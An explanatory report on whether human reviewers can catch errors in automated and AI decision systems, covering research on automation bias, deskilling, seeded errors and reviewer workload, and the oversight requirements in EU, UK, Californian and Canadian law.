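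People searching images are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. In laboratory experiments, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools in cluttered images. The participants missed a much larger share of the tools when only 1 per cent of the images contained one than when half did.

Attention also declines during a long session. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who was interested in how well radar operators performed, asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour. Reading benefit files is more varied than watching a pointer, so a caseworker's attention may last longer. But a reviewer who approves one correct result after another has a similar problem, because hours can pass without an error to find.

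Most experiments contain far more errors than a reviewer would meet at work. In the mammography experiment, 30 per cent of the later suggestions were wrong. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) studied radiologists reading a set of mammograms in which half showed cancer, a far higher share than in routine screening. Researchers need such sets because otherwise each participant would have to read thousands of images. But the hit rates in these experiments may be too high for reviewers of a system that is wrong once in a hundred cases. Participants may also take less care in an experiment than they would with a real patient, which could make the hit rates too low instead.

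As software improves, it will make fewer errors, but the reviewer's task will become harder. At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the reviewer in the example would see one wrong decision every two days.

### Can people do what oversight policies ask of them?

The legal scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that officials keep the discretion to override it, and some require "meaningful" oversight. Green concluded from the evidence then available that "people are unable to perform the desired oversight functions", and that such policies therefore create a false sense of security about faulty algorithms.

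Green's evidence includes both kinds of mistake. Police officers in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override risk assessments, but frequently to detain defendants whom the tool recommended for release. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green adds that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify a system's output, and that explanations do not solve the problem. He argues that if officials need to override an algorithm very often, the government should improve it or stop using it.

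Green mentions the Allegheny result in half a sentence. He accepts that staff overrode many errors, but cites other evidence that wrong outputs make experts' judgements worse. The Allegheny result deserves more weight because it comes from thousands of decisions by trained staff about real families, whereas some of the opposing evidence comes from simulated tasks. It also contradicts the claim that people cannot provide this kind of protection, at least if the claim is meant to hold everywhere.

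Elsewhere in the article, Green claims more cautiously that people cannot perform these functions reliably. The Allegheny evidence is compatible with that claim. The workers made up for many scores that were too low but were much less successful with scores that were too high, and they seem not to have discovered the fault that caused both.

His criticism of the policies is stronger than his general claim about people. The Allegheny workers could consult correct records that did not depend on the tool, and they knew how to decide a case without it. A law that only requires a person to make the final decision guarantees neither condition. Staff were also involved in Michigan's cases, and the agency still had to reverse thousands of findings.

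De-Arteaga and colleagues also question whether the Allegheny result would last. The workers they studied had learned to screen calls before the tool arrived. Staff who join later may never practise screening calls without a score, and the study could not establish whether these newer staff would override wrong scores as often.

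## Does familiarity with the program make reviewers better?

The Allegheny call workers had task familiarity, meaning they could judge a family without a risk score. An office that wants its reviewers to catch more errors could hire people with that experience, teach reviewers where the program tends to fail, or teach them to read its code. The available experiments suggest that experience with the work helps, and that training about a system is most useful when people learn which cases to doubt. There is much less evidence on whether reading code helps caseworkers. Reviewers may also lose skills they no longer practise, and a skilled reviewer still needs enough time for each case.

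### Experience of the work

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared decisions about tutoring made by tutors with those made by members of the public recruited online. When an AI system suggested a wrong answer without explaining it, the tutors were wrong 66 per cent of the time and the other participants 75.5 per cent. Both groups did better on the same questions when they saw no AI suggestion.

Without a suggestion, the two groups did not differ significantly. The tutors' experience may therefore have helped them resist bad advice more than it helped them decide alone. Their advantage was also no longer significant when the system gave written reasons for its answer. Experience also partly protected the radiologists who saw wrong mammogram suggestions.

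### General knowledge of AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested whether people who know more about AI defer to it less. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They then received advice, supposedly from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong.

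The researchers also scored each participant's background in AI. The table gives the estimated chance that a person changed their answer after advice from the AI system.

| Type of background | Lowest score | Peak of the curve | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (having heard or read about AI) | 19 per cent | 29 per cent | 22 per cent |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22 per cent | 25 per cent | 16 per cent |
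| Experience (using AI applications, programming) | 20 per cent | 25 per cent | 18 per cent |
| All three combined | 20 per cent | 25 per cent | 16 per cent |

People with a moderate background in AI were the most willing to change their answers. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The experiment compared different people at one moment, so it cannot show how a course would affect someone. But if individuals follow the same pattern as they learn about AI, a short introductory course could make a sceptical beginner more deferential.

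Some of the advice was correct, so the curve also includes people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, and it doesn't measure how often people caught bad advice. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, so the right-hand end of the knowledge curve is based on very few people. Skill at the task made a difference of similar size. People who had identified none of five practice aircraft correctly changed their answers more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for people who had identified all five.

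Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 US Army officer cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the advice, cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8 per cent of the time and the comparison group about 18 per cent. These estimates allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The paper also gives lower figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, which appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

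Knowing more about AI does not seem to explain the cadets' advantage. They scored much higher than the public on AI background, but within the combined sample that score did not predict who would follow wrong advice. The advantage may instead come from military training, the kind of person who enters West Point, or the three years between the two surveys.

The cadets' caution did not clearly lead them to reject more correct advice. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. However, the researchers counted anyone who kept their first answer as having rejected the advice, apparently including people who had been right from the start. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often either group actually rejected correct advice.

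### Warnings and known weaknesses

In the aircraft experiment, Horowitz and Kahn also tested a mild warning. They told some participants that the AI system had been extensively tested and others that its testing was still in progress. Those who heard that testing was unfinished changed their answers only 1.7 percentage points less often. The warning had a larger effect on the cadets, who switched in 4.6 per cent of cases when the adviser, human or AI, was still undergoing testing and in 8.5 per cent when it was fully tested.

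A general warning doesn't help a reviewer tell a wrong result from a correct one. It may only lower the threshold for rejecting a result, which raises both the hit rate and the false alarm rate. It may also have no effect, as with the recruiters and bankers who followed a discriminatory system as often as a fair one even after a warning.

People also become more cautious when they see a system fail. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), 577 participants saw an AI tool produce diagrams, of which 10, 30 or 50 per cent contained errors. The more errors people saw, the less they were willing to pay for the tool. This measures how much they valued the tool, but not whether they would notice its next mistake. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with software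 that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied.

A more specific kind of training teaches people which cases a system tends to get wrong. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, use two measures to decide whether a pattern is worth teaching:

coverage = wrong results that fit the pattern / all wrong results

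error ratio = wrong results that fit the pattern / correct results that fit the pattern

Suppose a fraud model produces 1,000 scores, 50 of which are wrong. Sixty of the claimants have moved recently, and 20 of their scores are wrong. The pattern "recent move" includes 20 of the 50 wrong scores, so its coverage is 40 per cent. Its error ratio is 20 wrong scores to 40 correct ones, or 0.5. A caseworker who doubts only the scores of recent movers can have a hit rate of at most 40 per cent. If the caseworker rejects all 60 scores without checking them, 40 of the rejections will be false alarms. The caseworker can use the pattern to choose which files to open, but can separate the 20 wrong scores from the 40 correct ones only by using the evidence in those files.

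A program may have few patterns like this. On a set of school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues found only one type of problem on which the language model GPT-4o had an error ratio of at least 0.5, and that type accounted for 11.2 per cent of its errors. The earlier GPT-3.5 Turbo had five such types, which together accounted for 37.6 per cent of its errors. Both models are now old, but a similar difference could arise whenever developers improve a system. A reviewer would then have fewer weaknesses to remember, and remembering them would help the reviewer find a smaller share of the remaining errors.

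Teaching these patterns has had mixed results. In an earlier experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, it made people more accurate at classifying images with a model's help, but not at answering exam questions with a language model. In Stringham and colleagues' own user study, people who had learned the patterns became better at predicting when the model would fail, but the person and model together were no more accurate. A person may recognise that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one. Recognising doubtful answers would still be useful in a benefits office where a reviewer can pass those cases to a colleague for recalculation.

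### Deciding before seeing the answer

An office can also withhold the software's answer until the reviewer has reached a view, but seeing the answer can still change the reviewer's mind. The dermatology physicians answered every question before they saw the AI assistant's advice, and still gave up about a third of their correct answers when that advice was wrong.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared two kinds of help on 122 questions that a model had answered with low confidence. Some participants saw the model's top two answers. Others worked through smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers to the whole question. Seeing the top two answers raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly. On questions it had answered incorrectly, the gain was 5.3 points, which could easily have arisen by chance.

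People who worked through the smaller parts, without seeing the model's answer, showed no such sign of relying on the model, but they also lost the benefit of its correct answers. On the questions the model had got right, they scored 25.1 points lower than people who saw its top two answers, which puts them about 8 points below people with no help. On the questions it had got wrong, their scores did not differ significantly from those of people who saw the top two answers.

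Other designs may do better. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes work by Buçinca and colleagues, who reduced overreliance by making people think before accepting an AI suggestion.

### Seeded errors

Airport baggage screeners mostly see harmless bags, so airports use software that inserts images of guns, knives or bombs into the X-rays of some real passengers' bags. Once the screener has responded, the software reveals that the threat was artificial and records whether the screener caught it.

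A benefits office could do the same with seeded errors, which are known wrong results placed among genuine results. They give reviewers practice with faults they rarely meet, and immediate feedback on what they missed. They also make objecting more worthwhile, because more of the reviewer's rejections are justified. For the reviewer with 500 decisions a day, only one rejection in nine was justified. If the office adds ten seeded errors to the five real errors and the reviewer still catches 60 per cent, nine of about 34 rejections will be justified, or more than one in four.

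Seeded errors also measure the hit rate, because the office knows how many wrong results it planted. Suppose it plants 100 over ten working days and the reviewer catches 60 of them, along with 30 real errors. If real errors are as easy to spot as seeded ones, the office can estimate how many there were:

real errors = real errors caught / hit rate on seeded errors = 30 / 0.60 = 50

The reviewer has probably missed about 20. But if the planted errors were too obvious and the reviewer catches only 30 per cent of real ones, there were 100 real errors and the reviewer missed 70. Anyone planting errors in the invented benefit system should therefore include awards of £70 that should be £80, as well as implausible awards of £0. The office also can't plant an error it has never thought of, such as its own misreading of the statute.

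The number of seeded errors matters too. For a measured hit rate s based on n seeded errors, the approximate 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(s × (1 − s) / n)

If a reviewer finds 60 per cent of 100 seeded errors, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. With only 20 seeded errors, it is about 21 points, which is too wide to distinguish a good reviewer from a mediocre one.

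The office also has to check a sample of rejected results to estimate the false alarm rate, which seeded errors do not measure. It must also remove every seeded error before a claimant receives the decision.

Many of the experiments in earlier sections used planted errors in this way, such as the wrong mammogram suggestions and the faulty spreadsheet. They show that the method works for measuring how well reviewers catch errors, but they did not test whether reviewers of AI decisions improve when their employer plants errors for months.

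### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers who leave most of a task to software may lose the familiarity with the task that they need to notice the software's errors. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that, in late 2021, introduced AI to mark suspicious growths (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). After that, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was switched on.

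The researchers looked only at examinations without AI, and compared the three months before the introduction of AI with the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) after. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

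The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else that changed over the same months could explain the fall. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, who warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would reduce the number of adenomas, but more of them were men, which would increase it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. But the average number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed.

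van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the same title, argued that doctors may redirect their attention to other parts of the examination when a tool takes over the search. They recommended regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. In reply, the Polish researchers described their study as a source of hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

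A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | While using AI | After its removal |
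|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9 per cent | 39.5 per cent | 36.3 per cent |
| More than 1,000 | 28.3 per cent | 26.7 per cent | 27.2 per cent |

The less experienced doctors found more while they had the AI's help. After the AI was removed, their rate appeared higher than before they had used it, but the difference almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor had performed each examination. The trial therefore gives no clear evidence that using AI taught them to find more on their own. The experienced doctors did not improve, nor did they clearly get worse. With so few doctors, the trial could have missed a modest change in either direction.

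The two studies do not necessarily conflict. When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. A caseworker who sees a program's results every day is more like the Polish doctors.

Training with AI from the start may not be harmful either. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported better results from doctors trained with AI than from those trained without it, but the study included only six doctors.

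### Time per case

Even a well-trained reviewer can't read documents they have no time to open. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a post by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), gives the example of someone who must oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each every day. That is 10,000 pages, or about 21 pages a minute over an eight-hour day.

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* in which specialists in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about looking for the system's particular weaknesses or focusing on borderline grades.

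A reviewer who is familiar with the program can find more errors in the same time by knowing which cases to recalculate. The reviewer who catches three of five errors a day has about 58 seconds for each of the 500 decisions. Recalculating randomly chosen cases instead, at ten minutes each, the same reviewer could check only 48 a day, and these would contain one error every two days on average. Suppose that six of the 500 cases fit a known weakness in the program and two of them are wrong. Recalculating the six takes an hour and exposes both errors. The reviewer then has 51 seconds for each of the other 494 decisions, and will catch almost two of the three remaining errors if the hit rate stays at 60 per cent.

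The hit rate might change, but there is little evidence on this. Horowitz and Kahn's participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch to AI advice in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both a shorter time limit and a more obscured picture. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors found more polyps than their senior colleagues and took slightly longer to inspect the bowel, a median of 10 minutes compared with 9. They may have been more careful or may have overestimated the size of small polyps. Neither result shows how many more errors a reviewer would catch with an extra minute per case.

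### Does a caseworker need to read the code?

A caseworker who could read the invented benefit program's code might notice the missing threshold. But only one person needs to find that fault. A programmer could do it and tell every caseworker which awards to doubt, and the office could then correct the program. Knowing the code would help even less with the fraud score, because the code does not show whether a particular claimant is honest.

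These are reasons to doubt that every reviewer needs to program, but they don't directly test whether programming helps a reviewer. Horowitz and Kahn's experience score combines programming with the use of everyday AI applications, and their participants never saw the code of the system that advised them. The developers who searched a web application for security flaws did read code, and the more experienced ones were not reliably better. But they were inspecting a program rather than judging individual cases.

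An office could test whether familiarity with the program helps by randomly assigning caseworkers to training in the code, training in the system's known weaknesses, or extra practice at deciding cases unaided. It could then plant the same errors in each group's work, compare what share of them each group catches and how often it raises false alarms, and repeat the test some months later to see whether any gains last. If it also varied the time allowed per case, it would learn whether training in the code helps caseworkers catch more errors than an extra five minutes would.

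## What does the law now require reviewers to know and do?

The main rules on human review in Europe, the United Kingdom, Canada and the United States differ in how much the reviewer must know about the system. The least demanding call for someone who knows the work and has the power to change the result. Others call for someone who can interpret a score, understands where the system tends to fail, or has training in its design. None of them requires a caseworker to read code, and none mentions recalculation.

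Most of these duties fall on the organisation that uses the software or the company that supplies it. A reviewer who skims a file may therefore put their employer in breach of data protection law without breaking it themselves. Who is liable for any error the reviewer misses is a separate question.

### Authority and competence

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied to both rule-based programs and trained models since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, state their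 case and contest the decision.

The EU's data protection authorities described what the human reviewer has to know in guidelines they adopted in February 2018, which the AEPD quotes. Article 22 itself does not cover this. Under the guidelines, the reviewer should have "the authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the software's results without any real influence on them, the decision still counts as solely automated. The guidelines don't bind courts, but the authorities that wrote them also enforce the GDPR.

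Competence to change a decision most naturally means familiarity with the task, so a benefits officer who knows the statute could qualify while knowing very little about the computer program. The duty to consider all the relevant data may do more to expose errors. In the benefit example, the payslip is relevant data, and an officer who opens it will find the clerk's typing mistake.

Having a person make the final decision may not be enough to avoid Article 22. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the score is decisive in another company's decision about the person. Article 22 therefore still applies when a bank clerk refuses every applicant below a certain score, however well the clerk knows banking.

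The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 uses similar words for companies that organise work through an app, such as food delivery services. Article 10 requires a platform to have enough staff to oversee its automated decisions. These staff must have "the competence, training and authority necessary to exercise that function", which includes overriding a decision, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must evaluate the effects of its automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part.

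Under Article 11, a worker can ask for an explanation of a decision from a contact person, who needs the same competence, training and authority. The worker can then ask the platform to review the decision, and the platform has two weeks to give a precise and substantiated written reply. Suppose a courier says that she made 20 deliveries and the app refused to pay for two of them. The reviewer can hardly write such a reply without checking the delivery records, so Article 11 may lead to recalculation in a simple pay dispute even though it doesn't mention recalculation.

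Member states have until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. EU directives bind states, so a courier generally can't rely on this one against a private company until her country has passed its own law.

### Knowing how to read the result

California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology, which took effect in January 2026, are more specific about what the reviewer must know. They apply to businesses that use it for significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and healthcare. Businesses already using it have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

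The regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. For a business to avoid that category, its human reviewer must "know how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision", analyse that output and any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Otherwise, the business must tell people about the technology and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

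Suppose a corporate landlord gives prospective tenants a score from 0 to 100. The reviewer must know whether 70 is good or bad, and what the score is meant to predict. A reviewer who thinks 70 is the probability that a tenant will pay the rent, when it is a rank among applicants, can't interpret it. But the reviewer doesn't have to know which facts produced the 70. California's condition therefore requires less than full familiarity with the system.

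### Understanding the system in outline

European regulators have interpreted data protection law as requiring reviewers to know more than its brief text states. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, divides human involvement into four parts. The first, which it calls competence, is the formal power to change the outcome. A prison officer who must carry out a judge's parole decision lacks this power, even if the officer can see that an algorithm overestimated the prisoner's risk of reoffending. The second is preparation and training, which should enable the reviewer to evaluate both the decision and the system's capabilities and limits.

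The third part is independence and diligence. The AEPD treats diligence separately from knowledge because a well-trained reviewer may still be under pressure to agree with the software. An employer may limit how many results a reviewer can dispute, or may have spent so much on a system that staff are reluctant to question it. The AEPD wants organisations to keep reviewing the process and to obtain assurances that reviewers are diligent, in some cases by having more than one person supervise.

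The fourth part is means, which covers time, software tools and information. The reviewer should be able to find out how the organisation collected the input data and what contextual data the system left out.

In the Netherlands, the March 2025 consultation document *Meaningful Human Intervention* expected reviewers to have a general understanding of the algorithm, and suggested that organisations also ask whether their reviewers know basic statistics. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) presents the final version, published in July 2025, as practical help with designing human review. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the guidance calls for adequate AI literacy, manageable workloads and monitoring of how often reviewers override the system.

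The authority applied this standard to the Dutch tax administration a few weeks later. The administration was using more than 100 tools to select tax returns and other cases for closer attention, only a small number of which used machine learning. In its *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), the authority wrote that an employee must understand at least in outline how a tool selects a case and how their own assessment shapes the final decision. The employee must also be able to go against the tool. Time pressure or an unclear system can make the review meaningless.

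The administration said that people were involved in the decisions that followed from more than three-quarters of the tools. The authority did not take this as proof that their involvement was meaningful, and told the administration to assess whether it was. The administration's answers suggest a reason for doubt, because for more than a quarter of the tools it did not know or did not state how many rules they contained. For almost 15 per cent, nobody had recorded how the selection criteria came about. The oldest tool dated from the mid-1990s. A caseworker can't learn in outline how a program works if the office doesn't know what rules it contains, even when each rule is simple enough to read.

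### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

Since 5 February 2026, Article 22A of the UK GDPR has treated a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the use of software to evaluate or predict something about a person. The ICO says that profiling is often complex, which makes it hard for a reviewer to explain or challenge the result. A fraud score will therefore need closer scrutiny than an award calculated with a short formula.

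Parliament set almost the same test for police forces and other law-enforcement bodies in the amended provisions on *Automated individual decision-making* (2018). Those provisions cover only decisions that adversely affect the person, whereas Article 22A also covers favourable ones.

Neither statute explains what the reviewer has to know, but the ICO does in its draft guidance of March 2026. It says the reviewer should be "suitably trained and qualified to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations, and risks". The reviewer should also consider the data and factors behind the decision, have the discretion to change it, and do all this for every person before the decision takes effect. The organisation should record how the reviewer was involved. People who only designed the system don't count as reviewers, because they finished their work long before the case arose.

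The word "logic" could make a practical difference for rule-based programs. A benefits officer who knows the statute and learns in training which threshold the program uses has enough information to spot the specification error. For a large trained model, "logic" can hardly mean the individual weights. It could mean the facts the model uses and broadly how it combines them, but the ICO does not say how much detail is enough.

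The ICO's draft guidance may still change. The consultation on it was due to close on 29 May 2026, according to the law firm Burges Salmon in *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*. The ICO is also developing a code of practice on AI and automated decision-making.

UK law usually lets an organisation fully automate significant decisions if it provides safeguards, including human intervention when someone asks for it. Stricter limits apply to sensitive information such as health data. How much reviewers must know therefore matters most when an organisation says its decisions are not solely automated, because that claim depends on their review.

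### Checking that reviewers take care

A reviewer can have all the required knowledge and still fail to use it. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its findings on recruitment, describes a manager who receives a red, amber or green score for each job candidate. The manager was trained to review every score, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the rejections of red candidates solely automated, even though a trained person with full authority clicked the button.

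Most employers the ICO contacted believed that their software only supported human decisions. The evidence often suggested that it did more than that, especially for low-scoring candidates. A wrong score does the most harm to these applicants, since nobody at the company is likely to discover that it turned away someone suitable.

Regulators have suggested several ways to check reviewers' diligence. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit materials, advises organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload, log every override and the reasons for it, and have a process for re-examining an unreliable reviewer's work. It also suggests, as an option, testing reviewers with deliberately misleading information to see whether their input is meaningful.

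The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) contains more detailed suggestions for the EU's own institutions. New staff should have mandatory training on a system's limits and possible failures, with exercises based on known cases. At least two people should independently oversee decisions with legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights. Institutions should cap each reviewer's workload per shift, regularly test how staff decide without the system, and plant anomalies to measure how accurately and quickly reviewers respond. After a system update, an institution should reconsider the whole review procedure, because a change in the system's logic can make earlier training obsolete.

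Much of the checklist fits the evidence on how reviewers perform. Planting anomalies lets an institution estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch. Testing staff without the system could show whether they are losing the skill to decide alone. The checklist also suggests measuring how often reviewers override the system, but an institution can interpret that rate only if it knows which overrides were right.

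The EDPS says its checklist is a self-assessment tool, not a formal test of compliance, so an institution that plants no anomalies has not necessarily broken the law. But if its reviewers approve everything, it may find it hard to show that they are doing more than rubber-stamping.

### Five abilities in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act describes in more detail than data protection law what a reviewer should understand, but it covers fewer programs. It does not apply to software that only carries out rules written by people, so it would not cover the invented benefit formula or an averaging rule like the one in Robodebt. A trained fraud model that a benefits office uses to decide whether to stop payments would probably count as high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke benefits.

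Article 14 applies mainly to the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Paragraph 4 lists five things the system must enable them to do.

| Point | What the reviewer must be able to do | Example with the fraud score |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | "Properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions | Know that scores are less reliable for people who have just moved, and report a sudden rise in high scores |
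| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Know that people tend to accept a score even when the file contradicts it |
| (c) | Correctly interpret the output | Treat 0.8 as an estimate of probability and not as a finding of fraud |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Continue a payment despite a score of 0.8 |
| (e) | Intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely | Halt the scoring when many results look wrong |

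"Properly understand" in point (a) refers to the system's capacities and limitations, not its code or weights. Article 13 gives an idea of what these include. It requires the provider to supply instructions that state the system's expected accuracy, the known circumstances that may reduce it and, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people. A reviewer who has absorbed these instructions has system familiarity. But the instructions can't cover a weakness the provider hasn't discovered, so a reviewer could understand them fully and still have no reason to doubt a mistaken score.

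Point (b) only requires that reviewers can stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since the recruiters and bankers in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment did not correct for a discriminatory system despite a warning.

All five points apply "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 ties the extent of oversight to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A provider could reasonably supply a short guide for a system that ranks uncomplicated applications, and much more for one that helps decide whether a family loses its income. But a provider could also argue that a short guide is "appropriate" for busy caseworkers even in the second case. The Act does not set training hours, a pass mark or a minimum hit rate.

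Article 26(2) requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The benefits office therefore can't put an untrained temporary worker in charge of overseeing the fraud model and rely on the provider's good design. The Act again sets no fixed measure of what is "necessary" and leaves the office to decide what training its staff need.

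### Two people for a face match

Article 14's most concrete duty concerns remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule doesn't cover software that only confirms that people are who they claim to be, for example at a passport gate.

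Suppose each reviewer catches 60 per cent of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept a false match in 16 per cent of cases:

0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16

Together, the two reviewers have a hit rate of 84 per cent, but they will also reject more correct matches than one would alone. If each wrongly rejects 5 per cent of correct matches, at least one of them will reject a correct match almost 10 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95² = 0.0975).

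The improvement will be smaller if some false matches are hard for everyone to spot, as some errors in Panko's spreadsheet were. The requirement to verify separately at least keeps the second reviewer from following the first.

The Act does not require the two-person check in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats the check as disproportionate. Police forces are among the most likely users of this technology, so in some countries the Act's strictest review duty may not apply to much of the work it seems best suited to.

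### Later dates and a draft standard

A 2026 amendment postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, which include benefits, recruitment and remote biometric identification. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety legislation already covers.

Under the European Commission's 2026 draft guidelines, human involvement does not change a system's risk class, so an office couldn't avoid the duties for a high-risk fraud model by having a caseworker approve each score. By contrast, a meaningful human review does take a decision out of the GDPR's Article 22 rules on solely automated decisions. An office could therefore avoid the Article 22 rules through the caseworker's review and still have to train that caseworker under the rules for high-risk systems.

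European standards bodies are drafting a standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, that could make the AI Act's general wording more specific. DIN, the German standards institute, published its edition of the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026 for public comment until 7 October. An annex links the draft to the Act's requirements. If the Commission accepts the final standard for this purpose, systems that follow it will be legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

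The draft's contents list has separate headings for awareness of automation bias and for testing for it. A requirement to test would go further than Article 14(4)(b), which mentions only awareness. Other headings cover reaction times, overload, training material and support for interpreting outputs. The draft distinguishes retrospective review from continuous monitoring and from intervention after an alert, and has a heading for situations where real-time intervention is technically infeasible.

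For remote biometric identification, the draft's headings include reviewers' independence, their competency and technical measures to prevent unreviewed results. No other part has a heading on reviewers' competency, and no heading mentions recalculation or source code. The headings don't show how strict the requirements are, and the committee may still revise the text after the consultation.

### Training in a system's design

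Canada's federal government has a more direct rule about reviewers' familiarity with a system. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to train employees in a system's "design, function, and implementation" so that they can review, explain and oversee it. The directive covers systems that federal departments have developed or bought since April 2020, and it explicitly includes rule-based systems as well as machine learning.

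The amount of training employees need depends on the effects of the decisions. A department answers a questionnaire that places each system at one of four impact levels.

| Impact level | Likely effects of a decision | Training about the system | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | None | Software may decide |
| II | Likely reversible and short-term | Documentation on its design and functions | Software may decide |
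| III | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | Documentation and training courses | A person must decide |
| IV | Irreversible and perpetual | Documentation, recurring courses and a way to verify that employees completed them | A person must decide |

Knowing a system's design could help employees find faults that they would miss with only a general knowledge of its limits. In the invented benefit program, an officer who knows the statute could find the specification error by reading the design document, which should state the threshold. The officer would not find the coding error there, because the document would include the threshold that the programmer left out of the code.

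The levels depend on how much harm a decision could do, not on how hard its errors are to find. A short formula that can end someone's right to stay in the country may therefore require more training than a complicated model that schedules appointments. This is a sensible way to allocate effort, but it does not ensure that employees receive enough training to check a particular program. After a course on a complex model, all the employees may be certified but still unable to recognise a wrong score.

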